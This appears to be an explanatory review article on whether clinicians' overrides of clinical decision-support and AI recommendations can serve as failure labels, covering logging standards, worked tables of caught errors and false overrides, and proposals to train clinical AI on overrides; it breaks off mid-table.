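# Expert overrides as evidence of AI failure, and how deference distorts them

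## Override records and failure labels

An override record is an entry in a software log showing that a professional rejected or changed a computer system's recommendation. Most research on these records comes from hospitals, where prescribing software has long warned doctors about doses, allergies and drug interactions and recorded their responses. Courts and banks can produce similar records, for instance when a judge releases a defendant whom a risk tool rated as dangerous or a loan officer turns down an applicant whom a model had approved.

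The spread of AI has given these records a second possible use, which is to measure how often the AI fails or to train a better one. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, describes clinicians as moving from making decisions to reviewing AI output, which they accept, reject or revise. Both uses require cases marked right or wrong. An override looks like such a mark, made by an expert without extra labeling work, and *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) is one of the works that propose training clinical AI on overrides. How useful overrides are for either purpose depends first on what the software records.

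### One recommendation from start to finish

Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, tracked one set of recommendations across a network of 15 primary care clinics. The recommendations came from a system that looked for patients with chronic kidney disease whose blood pressure had stayed too high. The system used fixed rules rather than machine learning, but the sequence of events would be much the same with an AI model.

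When the doctor opened the patient's chart, a window appeared with an explanation and an order already ticked. The order was lisinopril, 5 mg, for a patient who took neither of the two usual classes of drug, or losartan, 50 mg, for a patient with a recorded allergy to lisinopril's class. The window stayed open until the doctor accepted the order, postponed the decision to the next visit, or overrode the recommendation and picked a reason from a list. Accepting the order only moved it into a "shopping cart", where the doctor could sign it, leave it pending or cancel it.

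Over the year of the trial, the window appeared 1,243 times. Doctors overrode it 742 times, about 60%, and deferred it 182 times. Only 11 of the overrides carried the reason "will order different dose", which most clearly shows a doctor changing a recommendation instead of refusing it. Doctors often accepted a recommendation by placing the order in the cart but did not sign it. They signed 33% of these orders when the system proposed starting a drug of lisinopril's class, and 12% when it proposed raising an existing dose. The acceptance rate for the same doctors would therefore be much higher if a log counted clicks instead of signatures. Some doctors also closed the window and prescribed the same drug by the ordinary route. Samal and colleagues found four prescriptions that doctors had apparently signed by mistake, one of which was discovered when a patient asked why a drug they had never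 taken was on the list.

An *override* is a recorded decision by a professional to reject or change the system's recommendation. An *acceptance* is a recorded decision that matches the recommendation, whatever the reason. For example, a doctor may accept a dose after checking it, or out of deference, meaning because the system proposed it. The *override rate* is the share of recommendations that professionals override. Deferrals fit neither definition, and counting them as overrides would raise the rate in this trial from 60% to 74%.

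### What the log holds and leaves out

HL7, an organisation that writes standards for exchanging health data, has specified what a log of this kind should contain. Under HL7's *CDS Hooks*, a decision-support service sends its advice to the health record on a "card", and the record software can report what happened to the card. The report contains the card's identifier, the outcome, any suggestions the doctor accepted, the time, and optionally a reason and a comment. It doesn't identify the doctor or patient, so the service has to work out who they were by matching the card to the request that prompted it.

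HL7's *StructureDefinition CDSHooksFeedback* allows only two outcomes, accepted and overridden, and its validation rule treats any other value as an error. If a doctor agrees with the recommended drug but halves the dose, the software must record her decision as one of the two. If a doctor doesn't interact with the card showing the advice, the service receives no report, partly because she might still act on the advice later.

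US regulators have asked for slightly more. In *Decision support interventions* (2025), ONC, the federal office that certifies health-record software, listed the minimum that exported feedback must include: the intervention, the action taken, any feedback from the user, the user, the date and the location. ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* has since removed and revised requirements in the certification programme, so the list is best read as the 2025 minimum.

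Neither list has a field for whether the advice was right, what the doctor thought before she saw it, or what happened to the patient afterwards. The outcome may be elsewhere in the health record, but someone has to find it, connect it to the recommendation and interpret it.

### Labels and ground truth

In machine learning, a *label* is a mark attached to an example that gives the answer a system should have reached. Developers use labels to train a system and to score it. The simplest kind is a *failure label*, which marks one AI output as wrong. Every failure label depends on a *ground truth*, the standard against which someone judges the output. In medicine, this is also called a reference standard.

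Anyone who calls a recommendation wrong is judging it by some standard, even if they don't mention which. For a drug dose, the standard might be a published guideline, a blood test a week later, the patient's survival, or the verdict of a panel of specialists. These standards can conflict, since a dose that follows the guideline may still harm an unusual patient, and a patient may recover despite a bad dose.

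A working system rarely has any of this at the moment of decision. If a reliable answer were already available, there would be little reason to ask for a recommendation. The blood test and the recovery haven't happened yet, and if the doctor prescribes something else, nobody will see what the recommended dose would have done. A panel of specialists could give an answer sooner, but no hospital can convene one for every prescription.

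Ordinary logs record overrides but don't label failures, so failure labels tend to come from later review. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) adapts for AI the meetings where hospital staff review deaths and complications. In one of its five illustrative cases, an AI system turned an antibiotic recommendation into a specific dose for a child without taking the child's weight into account. A reviewer can call that a failure for that reason alone, whatever the doctor did with the dose. The framework can even work from clinicians' reports when the system's audit log is unavailable, so a case can have a failure label but no override record.

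Reviewing reported failures does not show how often a system is right, because that requires judging ordinary cases as well. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a procedure for doing this: record the clinician's diagnosis and plan before revealing the model's output, run a fixed version of the model on the same information, and score both against a standard chosen in advance. In its hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, the model is wrong in 75, and the unaided clinician is right in 60 of those. Such an audit shows how often clinicians are right when the model is wrong, but not whether they would have kept to their own view in those 60 cases after seeing the model's mistake.

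### Alerts, recommendations and scores

What counts as an override and what counts as a system error also depend on the type of output. ONC's definition of predictive decision support includes predictions, classifications, recommendations, evaluations and analyses.

When a doctor enters a medication order, the software may interrupt with an alert, such as a warning that the dose is too high. The doctor overrides the alert by going ahead with the order unchanged, and the alert is wrong if the order was fine. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied a less intrusive kind of alert in the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, a message that appeared beside the order without halting it. They inferred overrides from the orders themselves, counting one whenever a doctor left the daily dose, number of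 days and similar details unchanged after a dose alert, even if the doctor never noticed the message.

A recommendation proposes an action, and overriding it means doing something else or nothing. The window in the kidney disease trial was a recommendation, although its designers called it an alert. When the order is already ticked, a hurried doctor may accept it without much thought, so inattention can reduce the number of logged overrides. Inattention to dose warnings increases the number, because ignoring a warning is logged as an override.

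A risk score gives a number without specifying an action. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) classes a hospital software notice about influenza vaccination, with a button to order the vaccine, as actionable. It classes a notice that displays a child's raised early warning score, a measure of how ill the child is, as not actionable. One reason staff gave for dismissing the score notice was that the medical team was already at the bedside, which is hardly a complaint about the score's accuracy.

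It is also hard to tell from a single case whether a score was wrong. If a court tool gives a defendant a 30% risk of missing the trial and the defendant turns up, the score may still have been sound. Checking it requires the outcomes of many defendants with similar scores. A score can be overridden only if someone has set a threshold and said what should happen above it. A judge who departs from that rule may trust the score but disagree with the threshold or the prescribed action.

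### The four cells

In the simplest case, a professional accepts or overrides a recommendation, and a later review finds the recommendation right or wrong, which gives four possible results. The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 recommended doses.

| | Doctor accepts | Doctor overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation right** | Correct acceptance: 810 | False override: 90 | 900 |
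| **Recommendation wrong** | Missed error: 40 | Caught error: 60 | 100 |
| **Total** | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The *catch rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that professionals override. Here doctors overrode 60 of 100, or 60%. The *false override rate* is the share of correct recommendations that they override, here 90 of 900, or 10%. "False" means that the recommendation was correct under the chosen standard. It doesn't imply blame, since a doctor may have a good reason to depart from a correct recommendation, such as a patient who refuses the drug.

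In this example, the system fails 10% of the time and the override rate is 15%. Treating every override as a failure label would overestimate the failure rate by only five percentage points, but it would mislabel 130 of the 1,000 cases, marking 90 correct recommendations as failures and missing 40 real errors.

An override log gives only the bottom row of the table, 850 and 150. Three imaginary hospitals with 1,000 recommendations each show that very different systems and doctors can produce that same row.

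| Hospital | Wrong recommendations | Caught errors | False overrides | All overrides | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 90 | 150 | 60% | 10% |
| B | 300 | 120 | 30 | 150 | 40% | 4% |
| C | 20 | 18 | 132 | 150 | 90% | 13% |

The system at hospital B fails fifteen times as often as the one at hospital C, but their override totals are identical. The log provides two sums (caught errors plus false overrides, and missed errors plus correct acceptances), which are not enough to work out the four numbers. Learning the system's true error rate from another source still wouldn't show how many errors the doctors caught. With 100 wrong recommendations and 150 overrides, they could have caught all of the errors or none of them.

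Measuring how often experts catch AI errors requires judging individual cases, including those where the expert accepted the AI's output. A hospital that reviews only its overrides can separate caught errors from false overrides, but it can't count missed errors and so can't calculate a catch rate.

The records from Seoul have the same gap on a much larger scale. Doctors there received 102,887 medication alerts and overrode 65,616 of them, about 64%. Most of the alerts (67,212) were about dose, and doctors overrode 65% of those. In Yoo and colleagues' study, two clinicians checked a sample of charts and found that the rule for detecting overrides was 95% accurate. But they checked only whether the doctor had overridden the alert, so we still don't know whether the alert was right. Doctors could have reached a 64% override rate by sensibly dismissing needless warnings or by ignoring good ones.

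The gap also affects comparisons between doctors. Residents overrode 64% of their alerts and senior faculty 56%. Yoo and colleagues conclude that even experienced physicians still need the system's help, but these figures don't support that conclusion. The lower rate among senior doctors could mean that their alerts were more often justified, or that they accepted unjustified alerts more readily.

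## The proposal to count an override as a failure

Counting overrides as failures is appealing because an override log is easy to keep and grows with every case, though you can't tell from it which overrides caught errors and which were false. Kit Tempest-Walters (2025) makes the clearest argument for counting them in *Toward AI epidemiology*. The paper first appeared in December 2025 as "AI Epidemiology", and the journal *AI & Society* accepted a heavily revised version in July 2026. In the first version, an AI output fails if an expert overrides it, or if an expert accepts it and a bad outcome follows.

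### Counting failures like cases of a disease

Nobody can yet reliably explain why a large AI model gives a particular answer. Tempest-Walters argues that institutions can manage the risks without such an explanation, as public health officials have often done. In the 1950s, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill showed that smokers were far more likely to get lung cancer, and governments acted on this decades before biologists understood how smoke causes it. In the same way, a hospital or bank could record thousands of AI outputs in a standard format and look for features associated with failure.

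The format has eight fields. In the table below, the first three entries follow a clinical example in the revised paper, and the other five are invented.

| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | What the expert asked | Recommend tests for a heavy smoker, aged 45, with a persistent cough |
| Conclusion | What the AI recommended | Urgent imaging |
| Justification | The AI's stated reasons | Warning signs of cancer |
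| Risk level | How much harm a wrong answer could do | High |
| Policy alignment | Whether the conclusion fits the institution's rules | High |
| Evidential alignment | Whether the evidence supports the stated reasons | Medium |
| Override | Whether the expert contested the output | Yes |
| Corrective option | What the expert chose instead | Refer to a lung specialist, since the patient had a scan last week |

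In the revised version, a second language model, called the judge, fills in the first six fields. It reads the conversation and compares the output with the relevant policies and published evidence. The last two fields come from the expert's actions. Evidential alignment replaces the accuracy score used in the first version.

In the first version, overrides correspond to disease incidence (the number of new cases in a population over a given period), and the scores correspond to risk factors such as cholesterol. But an override is more like a diagnosis than a disease. A region that screens more people will report more cancers even if cancer has not become more common. Similarly, experts who check more carefully will override more outputs even if the AI has not become worse. Tempest-Walters writes in the revised paper that experts look harder at high-stakes cases, which can raise the override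 rate there even if the outputs are no worse.

Testing in the first version consisted of one specialist reviewing three eye cases. In the second case, the specialist overrode the output while agreeing with its "high" accuracy score. The definition counts this output as a failure even though the specialist agreed that it was accurate. This shows that such a conflict can occur, but three cases are far too few to estimate how often it does.

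### Four premises

The definition gives the right labels only if four things are true:

- Experts notice when an output is wrong.
- An expert who overrides an output is judging it to be wrong.
- An expert who accepts an output is endorsing it.
- Outcomes expose the errors that experts miss.

Experts notice some errors, but there are good reasons to doubt that they notice most of them. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight that grew out of a research seminar, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note that people struggle to stay alert through long periods of passive monitoring, that explanations of an AI's output don't guarantee understanding, and that relying on AI can erode the skills needed to check it. Missed errors would matter less if outcomes reliably exposed them later, so this premise depends on the last one.

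An override also doesn't always mean that the expert judged the AI to be wrong. The doctor in the table replaced a sensible recommendation because she knew about a scan that the AI didn't, and the expert in the revised paper's mortgage example also supplies context that the AI lacked. A recommendation made without such information could count as a failure of the AI, of the record system, or of nobody, and the yes or no in the override field doesn't show which.

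Acceptance is even harder to interpret, because the field records a "no" whenever the expert does not contest the output. Gaube and colleagues point out that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. They also discuss insulin pumps that adjust a diabetic patient's background dose automatically, often while the patient sleeps. The patient has the authority to override the pump at any time, but a night without an override hardly shows that the patient agreed with each dose.

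That leaves outcomes to find the missed errors. Take the earlier example of 1,000 recommended doses, in which doctors accepted 40 wrong doses and 810 correct ones. Now suppose that a bad outcome follows half of the wrong doses they accepted, and also 10% of the correct ones, simply because the patients were already ill. These percentages are invented too. The two-part definition would then produce the following failure labels:

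| | Recommendation was wrong | Recommendation was right | All failure labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor overrode it** | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| **Doctor accepted it, bad outcome followed** | 20 | 81 | 101 |
| **Total** | 80 | 171 | 251 |

The full definition gives a failure rate of 25%, compared with 15% from overrides alone and a true rate of 10%. Adding outcomes finds 20 more real errors, but it also labels 81 more correct recommendations as failures, and it still misses 20 errors because the patients happened to do well. A hospital could reduce the false labels by asking a reviewer whether the dose caused each bad outcome. But the labels would then depend on the reviewer's judgment, and counting overrides was supposed to make such reviews unnecessary.

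The second half of the definition would work much better in settings where bad outcomes are rare after correct recommendations and common after wrong ones. It works poorly for seriously ill patients, many of whom will do badly whatever the AI recommends.

### Overrides that lead to more overrides

In the first version, Tempest-Walters worried that his framework could entrench experts' errors. Suppose most doctors at a hospital share an outdated habit and override an AI that recommends a newer, better treatment. The log would fill with apparent AI failures, and the hospital might restrict the AI or pressure the remaining doctors to adopt the outdated habit.

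The revised design partly protects against this. The judge compares each output with written policies and evidence, so an output doesn't get a low score merely because doctors dislike it. Because the judge scores the expert's replacement too, a hospital could notice if its doctors kept swapping well-supported recommendations for poorly supported ones. The hospital could also compare the scores with what later happened to patients.

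The protection that scoring gives depends on the quality of the documents the judge uses. In the revised paper, Tempest-Walters had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judge treatment plans that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists had each written for the same 19 fictional rheumatology patients. On a scale from 1 to 3, GPT-4's plans averaged 2.11 for evidential alignment and the specialists' plans averaged 1.95. Tempest-Walters attributes the specialists' lower score partly to their brief justifications and partly to their use of evidence from outside the guideline given to the judge. A low score for the decision a doctor substitutes for the AI's could therefore mean that the doctor has an outdated habit or knows something the guideline leaves out.

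A message planned in the first version would make entrenchment more likely. In the sample message, an expert learns that colleagues overrode similar outputs 71% of the time. Tempest-Walters hid the underlying scores from experts to avoid observer effects, where seeing a measurement changes people's behaviour. The 71% figure could easily change their behaviour too. It gives an undecided expert a reason to override, and her override then counts towards the figure the next expert sees.

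Suppose, for example, that the 71% comes from 100 past outputs and that the AI has since improved. Without the message, experts would override 50 of the next 100 outputs, and the running figure would fall to about 61%. The message persuades them to override half of the other 50 as well, for a total of 75, so the figure instead rises to 73% (146 out of 200) despite the AI's improvement.

A message reporting that colleagues almost never overrode similar outputs could be more dangerous than one reporting frequent overrides. An expert who had spotted a real error might doubt her judgment and accept the output, which would lower the reported rate further. The override rate is useful evidence as long as colleagues judge the outputs on their own. Once everyone sees the rate, each new override adds less independent information.

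### The revised paper

The revised version shows experts the risk level and both alignment scores next to the AI's output, and Tempest-Walters accepts that experts who see a low score may be more likely to override. He concludes that override rates aren't a clean test of the scores' quality, and makes downstream outcomes the primary validation target instead. This is a large retreat from the first version, which counted an output as a failure if an expert overrode it.

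He plans to test the framework in three stages. The first is a pilot to check that the judge gives consistent scores in real institutions. The second would examine whether the scores flag the outputs that human raters would also mark down, and the third would link the records to outcomes that institutions already collect. So far, only the rheumatology demonstration has been done, and it mainly tested the judge's consistency. When the judge scored the same plans twice, it gave the same policy score 84% of the time and the same evidential score 81% of the time. That is decent consistency, but it doesn't show that the scores are correct, and the demonstration contains no patient outcomes.

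The revised framework still uses overrides but gives them less weight. A high override rate for one type of task shows that experts and the AI often disagree there, and the institution should investigate. Tempest-Walters puts more weight on the corrective options. If the AI keeps recommending one thing and experts keep choosing another, the institution learns both that they disagree and what the experts prefer.

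The paper's workflow figure shows a problem even with this smaller role. When an output scores high on both alignment scales, the software records "Override: no" and leaves the corrective option empty. The expert still has to confirm that the output is suitable before exporting it, but the override button appears only when at least one score is medium or low. An expert who disagrees with a high-scoring output therefore has no obvious way to record the disagreement.

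As a result, the log will contain no overrides of high-scoring outputs, however many of them are wrong. Low scores will also seem to predict overrides even if the judge assigns scores at random, because experts can override only outputs with a medium or low score. The interface's design produces this pattern, so it is not proof that the scores work.

The rheumatology demonstration didn't use the live workflow, but its published scores suggest what the log would have missed. In the first scoring run, seven of the 38 AI plans scored high on both scales, so the software would have recorded them as not overridden. In two of those cases, one of lupus and one of inflamed blood vessels, the specialists' plan scored low on both scales, so they had presumably recommended something quite different. The same rule would have flagged 12 of the specialists' 19 plans for review.

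### Overrides as a warning sign

Institutions can also use override counts without treating each override as an error. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding and other urgent findings in head scans. Senior clinicians and safety teams meet regularly, perhaps weekly or monthly, to look for "clusters of clinician overrides" and consider them alongside incident reports, IT tickets, changes in alert rates and patterns of false alarms and missed findings. If something looks unusual, they try to find out whether the cause is the model, the interface, the workload or a lack of training.

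This requires much less of the data. If overrides double in the week after a software update, the update is worth investigating, even if half of those overrides were mistaken. The team doesn't need to know which ones were right until it starts investigating. A log without such a rise is less informative, because an update that makes the AI wrong but more persuasive could reduce overrides, and the team would need its other signals to notice.

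Gaube and colleagues come closer to the original proposal in their air traffic control example. Developers there analyse which recommendations controllers accepted and rejected, to find possible failures in the algorithm and retrain the model. But safety engineers also diagnose the root causes of the problems that controllers report. This matters because a controller may reject a safe route based on information or preferences that the AI never received. Retraining on the raw rejections could therefore teach the model to avoid good routes.

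Regulation gives institutions another reason to keep detailed logs. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include recruitment software, to be capable of recording events automatically. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor both the product once it is on the market and how it operates when an employer uses it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns the logging requirement and the Act's other technical requirements into 488 questions for companies that build such software.

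A recruiter's override could be relevant to all of these purposes, but Punzi and colleagues don't mention overrides by name in their questions about logging. They ask companies about unusual error rates, appeals by candidates, and how the log records an employer's decision to suspend the system. They bring up overrides under the technical documentation, as a control that the company has to describe. They ask for tests showing that recruiters can detect anomalies and override or stop the system, and for evidence that the company's measures against over-reliance work.

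## What an override can mean

Labeling an override as an AI failure assumes the professional thought the AI was wrong. Suppose an AI recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a diabetes drug that guidelines now also recommend for heart failure, to three doctors with similar patients. The first doctor overrides the recommendation because her patient once had a dangerous reaction to the drug. The second overrides it because he has never started anyone on the drug and would rather refer the patient to a cardiologist. The third accepts it without much thought, as he does 95% of the AI's recommendations. The log shows two apparent failures and one success, but the drug may have been right for the second patient and wrong for the third.

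*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh and colleagues, April 2026) sorts overrides into five types by the reason behind them. The table applies these types to the same recommendation, in an example loosely adapted from the paper. The potassium and referral cases follow the paper, and the other three are invented.

| Reason for the override | Example | Was the AI wrong given its data? | Was it wrong for this patient? |
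|---|---|---|---|
| **Private information** | The patient describes a past reaction that isn't in the record | No | Yes |
| **Clinical disagreement** | The doctor thinks the patient's potassium is too high for the drug | Only if the doctor is right | Only if the doctor is right |
| **Workflow** | The patient came about an injured wrist and the visit is nearly over | No | No, but the timing was poor |
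| **Institutional protocol** | The clinic allows only cardiologists to start the drug | No | No, but this doctor can't prescribe it |
| **Lack of skill or confidence** | The doctor has never started the drug and refers the patient | No | No |

### Two kinds of error

A recommendation is wrong given the data if a competent reviewer with only the AI's information would reject it. It is wrong for the patient if a reviewer who knew every relevant fact would reject it. The first patient's record didn't mention the reaction, so the AI's recommendation was wrong for the patient but not wrong given the data.

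An AI can also make an error that turns out to be harmless. Suppose it recommends penicillin despite a recorded allergy, and the allergy turns out to be a clerical mistake. The patient can safely take the drug, but the recommendation was still wrong given the data, and the AI will harm someone if it keeps ignoring allergies.

Developers can correct the penicillin error by changing the model. Retraining won't help with the unrecorded reaction, because the hospital first has to add it to the patient's record. Retraining could also do harm, as it could with the air traffic controllers' rejections, because the model might learn to withhold the drug from similar patients who never had a reaction.

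Doctors seem to have useful information that algorithms lack. In *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), Alur, Laine and colleagues studied emergency patients with acute bleeding in the gut, whom hospitals can assess with a nine-input risk score. They paired patients with nearly identical inputs and randomly swapped the doctors' decisions to admit or discharge within each pair, many times. If the doctors knew nothing useful beyond the nine inputs, the swapped decisions should have matched patients' actual needs about as well as the real ones, but the real decisions matched better.

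Even so, the risk score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. A doctor can know something important and still weigh it badly, or make other mistakes that outweigh its benefit. So private information explains why an override might be right but doesn't guarantee it. The test also detects useful information across many decisions without showing which ones benefited from it.

### Overrides of sound recommendations

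Clinical disagreement is the kind of override that best fits a failure label, because the doctor has the same facts as the AI and reaches a different conclusion. But the doctor may be wrong. In Singh and colleagues' example, the patient's potassium is 5.6, which is above the normal range. A much higher level can disturb the heart's rhythm.

The trial evidence suggests that high potassium is a weak reason to withhold an SGLT2 inhibitor. *Early administration of SGLT2 inhibitors in hospitalized patients* reports pooled results from two heart failure trials, in which 6.1% of patients on the drug developed high potassium, compared with 7.2% on a placebo. *Rethinking Potassium Management in Chronic Kidney Disease* describes a larger analysis of 49,875 people with diabetes or kidney disease, in which the drugs cut the risk of seriously high potassium by 16%. A doctor might still want to treat the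 potassium first, but the drug is more likely to help with it than to make it worse.

The worry is understandable, since some other heart failure drugs raise potassium. *Physicians' Considerations and Practice Recommendations Regarding the Use of Sodium-Glucose Cotransporter-2 Inhibitors* traces the worry to an early analysis that found raised potassium in patients with impaired kidneys taking a high dose of one drug in the class. If many doctors share this worry, their overrides could entrench the mistake, as Tempest-Walters feared.

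Workflow overrides often mean "not now". In the kidney disease trial, doctors most often said they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Samal and colleagues interpret these as good clinical reasons for delay. But these reasons can fit more than one type of override. A doctor who repeats the measurement may lack time to discuss treatment, or may suspect the first reading was wrong. If the second reading is normal, the AI's recommendation was reasonable given the data but wrong for the patient.

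It is also unclear how to classify an override that happens only because the patient refuses the recommendation. AHRQ (2024) included research on why patients decline medical advice when it developed its own taxonomy of override reasons, but none of Singh and colleagues' five types is specifically for refusal. Whether the recommendation was wrong for that patient depends on whether the ground truth includes her wishes.

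Institutional rules can force an override even when the doctor agrees with the AI. Merdas, Abed and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to prescribing and insurance approval of SGLT2 inhibitors for heart failure*, surveyed 214 doctors in Jordan who treat heart failure, and 58 of them had no authority to prescribe these drugs. They also surveyed 98 doctors who review prescriptions for insurers. About 61% of these reviewers misclassified the drugs as treatments for diabetes only, and this error was the strongest predictor of a refusal to pay. Yet in one large trial, an SGLT2 inhibitor reduced deaths from heart disease and episodes of worsening heart failure by 26%, whether or not patients had diabetes. An AI trained on overrides from such a system could learn to make the same error as the reviewers.

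Lack of confidence seems to be common too. In *Barriers to SGLT2 inhibitor prescribing in primary care*, Dattani, Purssell and colleagues (2026) surveyed 109 primary care staff in England, mostly doctors. About three quarters supported using the drugs in suitable patients, but only 48% felt comfortable starting them, and the most common barrier was lack of experience. The survey was small and didn't involve AI, but it shows how a doctor could override a recommendation while agreeing with it. Dattani and colleagues think the problem is more unfamiliarity with a fairly new treatment than a limit on what these clinicians can do. Of the respondents, 56% said clear guidance would help.

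### How the AI would learn from overrides

Despite these complications, Singh and colleagues want to train clinical AI on overrides. Their method is based on one that developers use for chatbots, where people compare two answers and a model learns which they prefer. In their version, the two options are the AI's recommendation and whatever the doctor did instead.

The model starts by giving each action a value, *R*, which depends on the patient's condition and on how the clinic is paid. It also gives each doctor a capability score, κ, for each area of medicine. The probability that a doctor prefers an alternative *a′* to the recommendation *r* is then:

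P(doctor prefers *a′*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × [*R*(*a′*) − *R*(*r*)])), where β = β₀ + β₁κ

If the two actions have equal value, the doctor has a 50% chance of choosing either one. As the gap in value widens, she becomes more likely to choose the better action. The factor β determines how reliably she does so, and it rises with her capability because β₁ is positive.

For example, suppose the recommendation is worth one point more than the alternative. A doctor with a β of 1 would wrongly prefer the alternative 27% of the time, and a more capable doctor with a β of 3 would do so 5% of the time. Training works backwards from the doctors' choices to the values that would best explain them, and gives more weight to the choices of more capable doctors.

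The weighting is meant for cases like this one from the paper. An AI correctly recommends that primary care doctors start an SGLT2 inhibitor for heart failure. Of 50 doctors, 35 have little capability in this area, so they override the recommendation and refer the patient to a cardiologist. The other 15 accept it. A naive learner that gives every doctor a β of 1 estimates from the 70% preference for referral that referral is worth about 0.85 points more, and it stops recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues call this *suppression bias*, the loss of correct but difficult recommendations because most doctors aren't ready to carry them out.

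We can see the effect of the weighting by treating training as a vote. If each capable doctor counts three times as much as each less capable one, the drug wins 45 to 35. If each counts only one and a half times as much, the drug loses 35 to 22.5. The method therefore requires a rough estimate of how much better some doctors are, as well as which ones are better. Singh and colleagues leave the best form of the weighting to future experiments.

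The equation has a deeper problem. Because β is always positive, even the least capable doctor should choose the better action at least half the time under it, but the heart failure example depends on less capable doctors usually choosing the worse one. In another of the paper's examples, experienced internists override the drug recommendation 15% of the time, mid-career nurse practitioners 55%, and early-career nurse practitioners 80%. The equation can't produce the last two figures if the recommendation is better than the alternative.

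The equation treats a lack of capability as random error, but these clinicians all err in the same direction, by avoiding an unfamiliar drug. A separate term for how hard an action is to carry out would probably describe their behavior better. Without that term, an 80% override rate fits the model only if the recommendation is worse than the alternative.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this difficulty is quite general. They treat behaviour as the product of a person's goals and how well the person pursues them. Any behaviour is compatible with any goals if we assume the right pattern of mistakes. A doctor who always refers patients may think that referral is best, or may think that the drug is best but be afraid to start it, and we can't tell which by recording more referrals.

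Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that for any sensible account of someone's goals and mistakes, another account is about as simple, in which the person has the opposite goals and consistently acts against them. Inferring goals from behaviour therefore requires some assumption that doesn't come from the behaviour itself. Singh and colleagues assume that capable doctors tend to choose better actions, and they plan to check the results against patient outcomes.

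### Why a suppressed recommendation stays suppressed

A response log covers only the recommendations that the AI makes. Once the AI stops recommending the drug, the log can't gain any cases in which a doctor accepted the recommendation and the patient did well. A capable doctor may still prescribe the drug unprompted, but the log won't include her prescription. Even if the other 35 doctors later learned to use the drug, the log wouldn't show that they were now willing to accept the recommendation.

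Meanwhile, the override rate would improve. Suppose the AI made 1,000 recommendations a month, 100 of them for this drug. Doctors overrode 70 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900, for an overall rate of 16%. When the drug recommendations disappear, the rate drops to 10%, although the AI has become less useful. Some patients who needed the drug will get worse, but heart failure often gets worse anyway, so nobody has an obvious reason to blame the missing recommendation.

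Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their weighting doesn't automatically prevent this problem. They suggest occasionally bringing back recommendations that the model now ranks low, comparing its advice with guidelines, and tracking what it has stopped recommending.

### Inferring reasons and capability

The method depends on knowing why each doctor overrode the AI, but ordinary logs don't classify overrides by cause. Singh and colleagues propose using a classifier to estimate the cause from the alternative the doctor chose, her past overrides, her colleagues' responses and any reason she gave. These clues can be misleading because different causes can produce the same pattern. For instance, the classifier would treat repeated overrides in one area of medicine as a sign that the doctor is less capable there, but a specialist who had noticed a recurring flaw in the AI would also override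 it repeatedly. The classifier's output can include a measure of uncertainty, which is better than guessing, but the training still has to use its estimates.

Doctors' capability is also hard to estimate. The system starts with rough estimates based on credentials and experience, then updates them from the override records. It scores doctors by how well its current values predict their choices, uses those scores to revise the values, and repeats.

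Weighting overrides by doctors' estimated capability could make suppression bias worse. The paper proposes counting all overrides equally for the first four to eight weeks, so in the heart failure example, the system would start by learning that referral is better. The 35 doctors who refer patients would then look capable because they agree with the system, and the 15 who start the drug would look less capable. The next round could give the majority even more weight. Strong initial estimates of capability might prevent this, but the paper makes them weak so that new data can change them quickly.

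Singh and colleagues recognise the circularity and address it by comparing the trained model with patients' outcomes, starting again if its preferred actions are associated with worse results. This safeguard is sensible but relies heavily on outcomes, which may be missing or have other causes. This check is also the main protection if the most capable doctors share a mistake, such as the one about potassium. The method gives clinical disagreements full weight, so giving experts extra weight would make the AI learn their mistake faster.

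Research on judges supports giving some people's overrides more weight than others'. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed it. But Angelova and colleagues identified the better judges by estimating how accurate their decisions were. Agreement with a model trained on the judges' own overrides would have been a poor substitute for that estimate.

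Singh and colleagues report no evidence that their classifier identifies the right types, that the capability scores are accurate, or that the trained AI gives better advice. They also work at the company deploying the system, Altitude, which Prabhjot Singh and Abhishek Gupta lead. Altitude sells a platform for improving the performance of clinicians, mainly nurse practitioners. Singh and colleagues argue that override data is most useful when clinics are paid for patients' results, and they name ACCESS, a new payment programme within the US public insurance scheme Medicare, as the clearest example. CMS (2026), the agency that runs Medicare, lists Altitude Cares among the organisations it has accepted to take part, so the company could benefit if policymakers follow the paper's advice to expand such programmes.

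## What reviewers found when they checked clinical overrides

The most direct way to learn whether overrides mark errors is to have someone other than the doctor who made them check each one. Researchers have done this for medication alerts since the early 2000s, usually by giving pharmacists and doctors a sample of overridden alerts along with the patients' charts. The reviewers judge *appropriateness*, meaning whether the alert, or the doctor's response to it, was clinically justified.

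Most of these alerts come from fixed rules, not learned models. A rule might warn the doctor whenever she prescribes a related antibiotic to a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy, so one flaw in the rule can produce the same needless warning for thousands of patients. A learned model's errors can vary from patient to patient in ways that are harder to trace, and the model may recommend a treatment where a rule would only warn against one. The percentages below therefore don't measure how often doctors are right to override an AI. But the reviews do show that a doctor's response may not reflect the quality of the output, which can happen with any system.

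### Judging the alert and the response separately

Allison McCoy of Vanderbilt University and her colleagues designed a framework in which reviewers answer two questions about each alert. Was it appropriate to show the alert, and was the doctor's response appropriate? The answers give four possible results:

| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response |
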